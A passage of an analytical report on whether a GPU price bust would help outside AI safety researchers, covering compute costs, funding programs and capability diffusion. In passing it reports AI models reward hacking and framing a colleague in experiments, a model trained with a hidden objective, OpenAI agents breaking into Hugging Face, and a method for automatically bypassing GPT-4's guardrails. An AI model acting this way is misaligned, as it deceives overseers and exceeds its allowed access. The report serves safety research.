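Hao and colleagues also found that papers with more computing got more citations, though the link was weak for the number of GPUs and stronger for their combined speed. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this link in 13,921 papers on language processing in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of the computing power but only 27 to 32% of the citations.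 After adjusting for topic, year and team size, ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation rank only 3.5 percentile points higher.

So researchers can write influential papers with a few GPUs, but citations to finished papers don't show which experiments researchers gave up before starting.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable AI models. Academic labs produced about 65% of the models that used the most computing for their time in the early 2010s, and about 10% by the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own, and universities built one.

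Besiroglu and colleagues also compared 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. The share of papers by purely academic teams tended to fall in areas where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became more common in abstracts. Word counts are a crude measure of computing use, and the share may have fallen because companies hired academics in the most commercially promising areas. But the pattern also fits academics moving away from research they couldn't afford.

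### Why a median of four GPUs proves little

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, each has four GPUs. Sixty have ideas that four GPUs can test, and forty have ideas that need 64. The forty know they can't get 64 GPUs, so they choose smaller projects. The shortage has changed what 40% of the researchers work on, even though all 100 papers report four GPUs or fewer and nobody abandons a project for lack of computing.

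One respondent to Gelles and colleagues' survey described making this choice: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The respondent thought there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. An individual researcher may therefore lose little by avoiding expensive work, but the loss to AI safety could be greater if the expensive questions are important and the labs don't want to answer them in public.

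Most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. Only 17% had been training any models from scratch, including small ones with under a billion parameters.

Researchers also save computing within the projects they choose. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026), which tried to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, gives results from only one training run of the monitor per experiment, citing a lack of computing. Researchers normally repeat a training run with different random seeds, the numbers that set its random choices, because the result depends partly on chance.

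Results can differ widely between random seeds. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained the same 7B model twice, changing only the seed. In a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, one version did so 65% of the time and the other 39%. A group that could afford only one run would have published one of those figures without knowing how much it depended on the seed. At 150 H100-hours each, four extra runs would cost about $1,800 today and $640 at the lower rent. Repeating runs is probably the most reliable benefit of cheaper computing for researchers, since it needs no new ideas and few extra staff.

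More computing would not fix every failed experiment. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit EleutherAI wanted to watch reward hacking develop during reinforcement learning. It mainly used Qwen 3 models with 8B and 14B parameters, partly because they fit its computing budget. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for ways to do it. No run that EleutherAI could feasibly study produced high rates of cheating.

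The group then fine-tuned models on examples of cheating. When not told to cheat, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B exploited new kinds of flaws about 25% of the time, and the larger Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5% of the time. EleutherAI now suspects that it chose an unsuitable family of models. A bigger budget might have helped it find this out sooner, but might have achieved very little if spent on longer Qwen runs.

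### Do safety researchers need frontier models?

Surplus GPUs would be much less useful to outsiders if important safety research were possible only on the most capable models, which are mostly closed. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work on frontier systems. Sam Altman wrote the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. On this view, some dangers, such as skilled deception, appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods work only on them.

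Critics think researchers can make most of the progress with theory and smaller or older models. They see the labs' argument as an excuse to build ever more powerful systems, which adds new dangers and does little to help anyone control the systems.

If the labs are right, important safety results should mostly come from the labs, on closed models, around the time a new frontier model appears. If the critics are right, many should come from universities and nonprofits working on open models, sometimes years behind the frontier.

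Tice and colleagues' experiment supports the critics. A 6.9B model is tiny by current standards, but it was enough to show that a small change in training text can have a large effect on a model's choices. No outsider could have run this test on a finished frontier model, because it requires control over all of the model's training text. But the models in the experiment only had to pick one of two written answers, which is weak evidence of what a frontier agent would do during several days of work.

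Work by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gives some support to both sides. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that when Claude models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open-weight models with 7B to 120B parameters. In one version, a prompt described the ways to cheat and told the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. In another, the models learned about the cheats from invented documents, and only two of the four went on to use them.

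The wider misbehavior appeared in some models but was inconsistent. It was no stronger in the larger models, since the 7B model had the highest scores. So outsiders can study at least part of the problem without a frontier model, but Anthropic discovered it first, using models and training methods that no one else had.

The answer also depends on the kind of research. Theorists don't need a frontier model, and people studying model internals can learn a lot from open-weight ones. Someone testing whether a monitor can catch a deceptive model needs a model capable enough to have a chance of fooling the monitor. If no open-weight model is that capable, extra GPUs can't make up for it unless the researchers can also train a much better model.

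### What cheap GPUs can't buy

*Activation Oracles* shows that some safety research requires access to a model's parameters as well as GPUs. The researchers used their method on three open-weight models and on Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed Anthropic model. Anyone with enough GPUs could repeat the work on the open models, but outsiders would need Anthropic's help to repeat it on Claude, because the paid interface returns text and not activations.

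Labs also keep most of their training methods private. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* explains that this makes it impossible to isolate how reinforcement learning affects the safety of frontier models, so the researchers trained smaller open models. Golechha and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's result applied to other models because they didn't know the details of its training or have Claude's parameters. They called this "a blocker" for their follow-up research.

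Extra computing could help outside researchers try more models and settings. But if their results still differed from Anthropic's, they wouldn't know whether the cause was the model, the training data or a step Anthropic hadn't described.

A lab can solve part of this problem by releasing an open substitute. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later published an open version on Anthropic's research blog so that other groups could test their methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Fully open models also help. Golechha and colleagues chose the Olmo 3 models because the developers had published the whole training process, including copies of the model from each stage.

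Skilled people are harder to replace. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large training runs need engineers who can divide a model among many GPUs and handle hardware failures. PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams, and few universities employ such engineers. Even EleutherAI, which has more experience than most nonprofits, had trouble setting up software to run reinforcement learning on two families of models.

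Good engineering can also save a lot of computing. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a 1B model on four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings. After testing many combinations of faster software and memory-saving methods, they lowered the estimate to 18 days on the same hardware. For that job, the better settings would save about as much money as a 56% cut in the rental price.

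Researchers are also short of time, and cheaper GPUs wouldn't give them more of it. Allen and Taufer describe academics who must write proposals, plan budgets and manage projects on top of teaching, often with little administrative help.

For many projects, labor already costs far more than computing. In Hao and colleagues' survey, a typical project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. If each contributor worked half-time and cost $60,000 a year, labor would come to about $40,000. If the project's computing bill were $710, as it was for *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a fall in the rent to $1.06 would save about $460, roughly 1% of the project's total cost.

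Projects that train models from scratch would save much more from lower rent. Tice and colleagues' main comparison required at least three new runs, which would cost about $177,000 at the November rent and $64,000 at the lower rent. The $113,000 saved would cover the labor costs of nearly three typical projects.

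## How could cheap computing reach safety researchers?

Most academics in the April 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing, so they would benefit from lower rental prices only through a grant, a public machine or a company's gift. Programs of each kind already exist, but many have strict conditions, and several depend on the same companies that a bust would hurt.

### What researchers can get now

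The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners later raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic are also partners. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects.

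Grants average about £450,000 per project and have to cover people as well as computing. Some grantees, such as economists at Yale and MIT who study incentives around AI systems, probably need few GPUs. Others, including a Stanford team that will test a new training method at scale, need many more. Grantees can also get cloud computing and credits for using the labs' models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar program this year.

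Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers time on public supercomputers but no money. In its latest large round, which closed in July, each project could ask for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, according to *AI open access call* (2026). The smallest award would cover two and a half training runs like those of Tice and colleagues, and the largest would cover 70. The round offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about 17% of what the machine can supply in a year. Renting 8 million H100-hours at November's price would cost about $24 million.

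The round's priority areas are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Safety is not among them. A safety project might fit under scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but assessors score proposals partly on how well they match the priorities. They also look for previous GPU use. The leader of an academic project must be employed as a lecturer or at an equivalent level.

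AIRR's smaller Gateway route looks more useful for most safety experiments. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026), it offers first-time users and people testing code up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, and it has no closing date. That would be enough for about 66 of the reinforcement-learning runs on small models described earlier.

The US counterpart, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire in January 2026, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) is making it permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. In September the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run it (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The center will provide training, technical support and a website for applications, while the computing comes from public machines and private partners. About 900 research teams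 and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years.

Granted AI, a grant-listing website, values NAIRR's awards at roughly $30,000 to $500,000 of computing per project. Researchers at US universities and nonprofits can apply, as can graduate students with a letter from a faculty member. Unlike AIRR's large round, NAIRR includes AI "interpretability, security and trust" among its main goals (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model).

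NAIRR relied heavily on gifts during its pilot. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft and a million GPU-hours from another partner. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models to study safety, evaluation and effects on society.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs for safety research and a team to help people use it. If the GPUs were never idle, they would supply 2.2 million GPU-hours a year. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* lists dozens of papers by the cluster's users. One showed how to bypass GPT-4's safety guardrails automatically, and another introduced a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie. But by September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy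 founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

Labs also pay directly for outside researchers' computing. Anthropic's four-month safety fellowship gives each fellow about $60,000 worth of computing, according to Granted AI, which is enough for one run like those of Tice and colleagues.

AIRR depends less on support from AI companies than the other programs do. The UK government will have invested over £350 million in its two main clusters by 2030 and has promised another £1 billion to expand public computing 20-fold, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. The Alignment Project and NAIRR combine public money with company support, while Anthropic's fellowship depends entirely on Anthropic.

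### Why budgets could fall along with prices

Donors pay for a lot of safety research outside the labs, and much of their wealth is in technology shares. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $36.6 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that this kind of safety organization "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

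The next wave of donations depends even more directly on AI shares. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, a commitment worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November share sale (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If the share price halved, the value of that commitment would too. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so a crash this winter would come before they could turn them into donations.

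TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just when it was most needed. Donors with more varied investments might also lose money, because a crash in AI shares would probably pull down other technology shares and cryptocurrencies. The field lost a major donor to a crash in 2022, when the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange wiped out his fortune. He had been a leading backer of effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving.

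A donor who wants to buy cheap computing after a bust needs assets that keep their value during the bust, such as cash or short-term government bonds. There is still a reasonable case for keeping AI shares, because they tend to rise when investors expect AI to advance quickly, which may be when safety work is most urgent.

The new fortunes may also be so large that enough money for AI safety would remain after a crash. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models donations from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI. In the main scenario, the money available for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field has only enough people and organizations to use $0.92 billion of it well that year. On those figures, the 2028 money could fall by 86% and still cover what the field could use well.

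Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and the result depends on both sources selling shares for cash in 2028. A crash before then would hurt much more, because most of the extra money would not have arrived. Donors who sold shortly before a crash would be in the best position, because they would have cash while computing rents were falling.

Public budgets would probably fall more slowly, since programs such as the NAIRR center have funding for several years. But a slump would reduce tax revenue, and politicians might conclude that people who warned about powerful AI had fallen for the same hype as investors. Safety researchers could then struggle to win new funding, even if the risks had hardly changed.

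Donated computing is harder to predict. Giving away an H100-hour may lose a company a $2.95 sale during a shortage, but in a glut it might cost only 18 cents if the machine would otherwise be off. Hyperscalers with idle GPUs could therefore afford to give much more. A neocloud short of cash might still cut its donation program to save on staff, and if it went bankrupt, its lenders' claims would probably come before those of researchers holding its credits.

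Researchers would get more computing from a gift as prices fell only if the gift were in dollar credits rather than a fixed number of GPU-hours. The company would also have to lower the posted price it charges against those credits, and posted prices could stay high early in a glut.

### What a smaller budget would buy

A group that spends $200,000 a year on computing gets about 71,000 GPU-hours at $2.80 an hour, which is between the October and late-November prices for H100s. If the rental price falls by 70% and the group's budget falls by 40%, it can spend $120,000 at 84 cents an hour and get about 143,000 GPU-hours, twice as many.

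But the same cut would apply to its staff. Suppose the group has a total budget of $1 million and spends the other $800,000 on five people at $160,000 each. It could cut both parts equally, or rent only as many hours as before and spend the rest on people.

| | Before | Equal cuts | Same GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Computing budget | $200,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
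| GPU-hours | 71,000 | 143,000 | 71,000 |
| Staff budget | $800,000 | $480,000 | $540,000 |
| Staff | 5 | 3 | 3.4 |

The group would lose at least one person even if it stopped renting GPUs altogether. Some of the extra computing could run AI agents that do part of the missing engineers' work, but someone would still have to choose the experiments and check the results.

The 70% price fall saves this group $140,000, or 14% of its total budget, so it is better off only if its budget falls by less than that. A group whose budget fell by 40% would be no worse off only if it had been spending at least 57% of its money on computing. Few outside safety groups are likely to spend that much, although a team that trains models from scratch might. Other groups would benefit from a bust only if their funding stayed largely intact.

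### Buying a bankrupt cluster with public money

A government could buy a large cluster from a bankrupt owner and let researchers use it. At $4,000 each, a tenth of their original price, 10,000 H100s would cost $40 million. They could supply 87.6 million GPU-hours a year, 11 times what AIRR offered in its large 2026 round.

With the purchase price spread over three years, each GPU-hour would cost about 33 cents if the government also owned the building that housed the machines. Moving them into rented space would raise the cost to between 69 and 96 cents, hardly better than renting GPUs at 84 cents. The 33-cent figure leaves out the price of the building, but the building and its power connection would still be useful after the H100s were obsolete. A public buyer should therefore try to get the whole site, or else rent GPUs.

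Speed is the main difficulty. Governments usually need time to approve a purchase and run a tender, while a bankruptcy auction might be over in a few months. Lenders can also bid the debt they are owed instead of cash. The universities' three-year delay in setting up FiberCo did little harm to the fiber, but a similar delay would use up much of the discount on GPUs. A government could save time by agreeing on a budget in advance and giving the machines to an existing operator. Isambard-AI already has an operator, and NAIRR will have one too.

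Safety researchers might still get very little of the computing. AIRR's priorities show that a public machine can easily be used mainly for other sciences. Voters might also object to paying AI companies' lenders for old chips. If the government reserved a tenth of this cluster for safety, researchers would get almost 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 440 runs like those of Tice and colleagues. Outside groups probably don't have enough engineers to use that much, so a smaller purchase might do just as well.

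*Local Compute*, a plan from the nonprofit Foresight Institute, offers grants for prototypes of much smaller machines, such as an AI cluster that an ordinary person could run at home, and for software that needs no expert to set it up. The software could help small groups use secondhand chips, though an eight-H100 server would still need too much power for most homes. The institute wants people to build now because it expects computing to cost more next year, whereas a bust would make it cheaper.

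### Renting together

Nonprofits and university groups could also pool their money to rent one cluster. If 20 groups contributed $60,000 each, they would have $1.2 million. After paying one engineer $150,000, they could rent 1.25 million GPU-hours at 84 cents each, enough to run 143 GPUs all year. On its own, each group could rent only about eight.

The total number of hours would be slightly lower because of the engineer's salary, but the groups could take turns. One group could train a model from scratch on 64 connected GPUs for 13 days while the others used the rest for smaller jobs. The pool would also have an engineer to fix problems, which many of its members could not afford on their own.

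This could happen within a few months if the groups already trusted one another and a nonprofit such as CAIS ran the cluster. National LambdaRail's founders pooled much larger sums for fiber, and Florida's universities got institutional backing in three business days. A pool that began with a one-year lease would risk far less than a government that bought a site. If rents fell from 84 to 50 cents just after the pool signed, it would overpay by about $425,000.

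Members of a shared pool would have to agree on who went first. The National Research Platform (NRP), a shared computing network led by the University of California San Diego, found people using A100s for jobs that didn't need them. NRP now limits access to those chips, except for groups that contributed A100s, according to its *Reservations*. This rule gives members a good reason to contribute, but groups with no money still get the least access. A donor could pay for some places in the pool and give them to the groups with the best proposals.

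### Signing a contract before prices fall

A nonprofit could arrange a contract now that takes effect only if rents fall below a set price. For example, it could agree to rent a million H100-hours at the market price if that price stayed below $1 an hour for 30 days. It would owe at most $1 million. The provider would gain a customer when it might badly need one, and the nonprofit would have settled security checks, technical setup and funding in advance.

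The funding is the most important part. A donor's promise to pay a million dollars after a crash might be worthless if the donor's wealth was in AI shares. The money would have to sit in safe assets, perhaps for years, while researchers who could use it today went without. Rents might also never fall far enough to trigger the payment. In the earlier examples of slower demand growth, they fell below $1 an hour in only two of six cases. They fell below $2 in five, but with a $2 trigger, each million hours could cost up to twice as much.

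Whether the contract took effect could also depend on the price index. The two H100 measures that EconoTimes reported in mid-October were on either side of $3, so a contract with a $3 trigger would have started under the index of completed deals but not under the median advertised price. Completed deals are the better measure, because sellers can leave advertised prices high even when nobody is paying them.

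Researchers who sign a contract for H100s might receive obsolete chips a few years later, so it would be safer to specify an amount of performance. The provider could also be bankrupt by the time computing prices fell. Signing with two or three providers would reduce that risk, and at least one should have substantial income besides GPU rental.

### Borrowing idle hours

Owners could donate hours on unrented machines and take the machines back when a paying customer appeared. Under a similar rule at AIRR, the government can pause users' access to make room for urgent national needs, although it promises as much notice as possible.

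Giving away a million hours would cost an owner about $180,000 at the minimum running cost, and researchers could start within days if the accounts and legal agreements were ready. The owner would risk little, since it could withdraw the machines at any time. It would probably forbid commercial use of the free hours, because otherwise its own customers might stop paying.

Interruptions would waste little computing time. Suppose a team trains a model on 64 GPUs and saves its progress every hour. An interruption would lose half an hour of work on average, or 32 GPU-hours. If that happened once a day, the team would lose about 2% of its computing, plus the time to restart. Interruptions would disrupt tests of many models and repeated runs with different random seeds even less, because each job is small. The greater danger is that the owner finds a customer halfway through a project and takes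 the machines back for good.

A company could also stop donating to researchers who criticized its models. It would have less opportunity to do so if it gave the hours to an intermediary that chose projects without consulting it. The NAIRR center could be well suited to this role, since it already coordinates private suppliers and safety-related research is among NAIRR's goals. A nonprofit could do the same for researchers outside the United States, and might use a small rented cluster to finish jobs that lost their donated machines.

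## Would cheap computing spread capabilities to less careful actors?

Anyone able to pay could rent surplus GPUs, including developers who do little safety testing and people who want to cause harm. The risk grows with the number of developers, even if small developers are as careful as big ones. Suppose each developer able to train a dangerous model has a 2% chance every year of releasing it carelessly. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with five such developers and about 33% with 20.

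### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how falling costs spread capabilities. A developer invests *i* dollars in training a model. The money buys an amount of computing *b* = *f_h*(*i*), where *f_h* depends on the price and quality of chips. The computing gives the model a performance *p* = *f_a*(*b*), where *f_a* depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Together, the two steps give:

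*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

Performance means a direct measurement of a model, such as how often it predicts the wrong word. A capability is something useful or dangerous that the model can do once its performance is high enough.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the money a developer needs to reach a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. These improvements also give each developer more performance for the same money, which is the performance effect.

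Leaders normally stay ahead because they also benefit from the performance effect, in which the same budget trains a more capable model as costs fall. For example, a big lab, a mid-sized company and a university group might each keep their budgets constant, with the lab's the largest and the university group's the smallest. As costs fell, the lab would be the first to train a model with some new capability. The company could afford to do the same later, and the university group later still. But by the time the company caught up, the lab would have reached a more advanced capability. Dangerous capabilities would probably spread in the same order.

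A richer developer's lead shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them now brings little gain.

The basic model assumes that all developers' spending stays constant, but the leaders' spending has grown much faster than others', which widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5-fold a year. If a leader spends 100 times as much as a smaller developer, and its budget grows at that rate while the smaller developer's stays the same, it will be spending 350 times as much a year later.

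### When a bust would narrow the gap

In a bust, the price of computing would fall while the largest investors cut their spending. Suppose the rent for a GPU falls by 70%, from $3 an hour to 90 cents. Before the fall, a leading lab spends $900 million on training, a mid-sized developer $9 million and a small group $90,000.

| Case | Leader's GPU-hours | Developer's GPU-hours | Small group's GPU-hours | Leader's lead over developer |
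|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bust | 300 million | 3 million | 30,000 | 100 times |
| Rent falls, budgets stay the same | 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 | 100 times |
| Rent falls, leader cuts its budget by 70% | 300 million | 10 million | 100,000 | 30 times |
| Rent falls, leader cuts by 70%, developer by 80%, group by 40% | 300 million | 2 million | 60,000 | 150 times |

The fall in rent doesn't change the leader's relative advantage, because everyone pays the lower price. The gap narrows only if the leader cuts its budget by a larger percentage than the others do, but a small developer that depends on nervous investors could easily have to make the larger cut.

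However, a dangerous capability can spread even if the gap between the developer and the leader doesn't narrow. Suppose training a model with that capability takes 5 million GPU-hours. The developer can train one in both the second and third cases, although the gap narrows only in the third. If a more advanced capability takes 500 million GPU-hours, the leader reaches it in the second case but not in the third. A bust like the third case would therefore spread existing capabilities while delaying new ones.

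A leading lab locked into long contracts at the old, higher rent could lose part of its lead even without cutting its budget. A leading lab that owns its GPUs could stop building data centers and sharply cut its capital spending without losing any computing for the time being.

### How a glut compares with the ordinary fall in costs

A 70% price cut lets a user buy 3.3 times as much computing for the same money, but AI gets cheaper by more than that in most years even without a bust.

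*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Across the tests, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls 3.3-fold, equivalent to the 70% cut, in log(3.3)/log(13) = 0.47 years, or 5.6 months.

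Those figures are for using a finished model. For training, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 15-fold a year.

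| Trend | Annual fall in cost | Time to match a 70% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model, average | 13-fold | 5.6 months |
| Using a model, just after AI first reaches a score | 75-fold | 3.3 months |
| Using a model, two years later | 4.7-fold | 9.3 months |
| Training a model, best guess | 15-fold | 5.3 months |
| Training a model, slow software progress | 3-fold | 13 months |
| Training a model, fast software progress | 75-fold | 3.3 months |
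| Better chips alone | 1.5-fold | 3 years |

The slow and fast rows use the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range for software progress, which runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. Other estimates are just as far apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found 2-fold to 6-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates 60-fold by looking only at how quickly developers match existing capabilities. Even with slow progress, a 70% price cut would bring a given model within a developer's budget only about a year early. Under the average trend for finished models, a price drop to the 18-cent running-cost floor would do so about 13 months early.

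Benchmark prices may overstate how quickly real work is getting cheaper. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that completing a task also involves failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, which probably get cheaper more slowly. Another noted that AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss. If a bust ended those subsidies, the labs' customers could pay more per token even as GPU rents fell.

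A bust might also slow software progress itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models much more than small ones: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If developers stopped training larger models, they might see fewer gains of this kind. If software progress slowed from 10-fold to 5-fold a year, then after about 21 months training a given model would cost more than it would have without the bust, even if rents were still 70% lower.

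There is little evidence for such a big slowdown. The experiments behind the paper used small models, and Epoch AI notes that AI kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computing, probably because of better data. But a bust may well spread capabilities faster at first and more slowly later.

### Who could do something new?

Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a few are enough to run it. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model without paying to train it again. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, which would fit on roughly 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

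| Activity | Hardware needed | Cost at November 2026 rents | Cost after a 70% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70B model | A few connected GPUs | $620 | $190 |
| Running one copy of a 1-terabyte model for a day | 16 connected GPUs | $1,100 | $340 |
| Running 100 copies for a day | 100 separate groups of 16 | $113,000 | $34,000 |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 2,000 connected GPUs for 58 days | $8.2 million | $2.5 million |
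| Training a model like Llama 3.1 405B | 16,000 connected GPUs for 80 days | $91 million | $27 million |

The fine-tuning cost comes from the *Activation Oracles* experiment described earlier. For the last two rows, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.8 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 30.8 million for Meta's Llama. Both figures leave out failed experiments and staff. The table prices DeepSeek's slightly weaker chips as H100s, which makes its cost a little too high.

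Small developers would gain little in fine-tuning, which is already cheap. A bill of a few hundred dollars probably wouldn't deter someone who wanted to train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. Small developers could gain more in training their own models. Many startups that could not pay $8.2 million for a run like DeepSeek-V3's could pay $2.5 million. They would still need engineers, data and a large connected cluster, and such clusters held their price better than small ones in November 2026. One of Barnett's main worries is that methods for training across several distant sites could reduce the need for a single large cluster.

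Criminals mostly need to run models rather than train them, so scattered small clusters would suit them. Running their own copy also avoids the monitoring that comes with a lab's paid interface. There are few public figures on how much computing criminals use, but a price cut would matter most for crimes that make little per target. A fraud that costs 10 cents of computing per target and brings in 5 cents on average loses money. If the computing costs 3 cents, it makes a profit and can grow until the criminals run out of targets.

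Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that the data centers now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If paying customers wanted far fewer agents than that, criminals would compete with researchers and ordinary businesses for the remaining capacity.

A few open-weight developers could have a greater effect than thousands of criminals. If one of them used a surplus cluster to train a much better model and published the parameters, everyone else could run it without a large cluster, and nobody could take it back. Safety researchers would also benefit from the release.

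Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a bust could help them, because they have state as well as private funding and already specialize in cheap models. American companies might raise prices or concentrate on military contracts, leaving poorer countries to adopt Chinese models. The article's premise that language models were reaching a plateau is out of date. Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 as it did before. But the funding argument doesn't depend on that premise, and a developer with state support could keep training through a bust that stopped its rivals.

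States could also buy the hardware itself. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia at roughly 105,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If export rules allowed the sale, a state could match Huawei's data center by buying one large cluster from a bankrupt operator.

Barnett is more concerned about losing track of chips. Most AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of big data centers, where governments could monitor it if they agreed to limit AI development. States that expected such limits might stockpile chips beforehand. A wave of bankruptcy sales could make this easier by scattering used GPUs among many small buyers, and Barnett thinks widespread dispersal might be impossible to reverse.

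Old chips could still pose a risk after their short commercial life ends. If software progress reduces the computing needed for a given capability 10-fold a year, one H100 could do two years from now what takes 100 of them today. Its owner might have no paying customers by then, but could still use it to train something dangerous.

### Could smaller budgets catch up?

MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders even without a bust. They compare a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with one whose budget starts there and grows 3.6-fold a year. The second developer pulls ahead at first, but then diminishing returns set in, and better chips and algorithms bring the prediction errors of the first developer's model close to those of the second's.

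The argument rests on how errors fall as computing increases. If a small developer has effective computing *C*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, its avoidable error is *AC*^(−*α*), where *A* and *α* are constants. A leader with *K* times as much has an error of *A*(*KC*)^(−*α*). The difference between them is:

*AC*^(−*α*)(1 − *K*^(−*α*))

The part in brackets cannot exceed 1, however large the leader's advantage *K* is. The part in front keeps shrinking as chips and algorithms improve, so the difference approaches zero.

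*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the same three researchers, shows that this result depends on the measure. Models built on small budgets eventually catch up on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, but on many measures without a limit they don't. For example, a software engineer who wants fewer mistakes on tasks lasting a few hours would eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models, while one who wants a model that can work alone for as long as possible would keep finding the expensive one better.

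The same distinction applies to misuse. A fraudster needs messages convincing enough to fool people, and once a model can write them, a better one may add little. But an attacker trying to break into a network has to overcome its defenses, so if a stronger model is defending it, the leader's advantage could remain important indefinitely.

On a measure of capability that has no upper limit and rises with the logarithm of computing, the gap between leaders and everyone else is log *K*, where *K* is the ratio of leaders' computing to everyone else's. The gap grows as long as leaders increase their spending faster than everyone else. If a bust stops that growth, the gap stays constant, and it narrows only if *K* falls.

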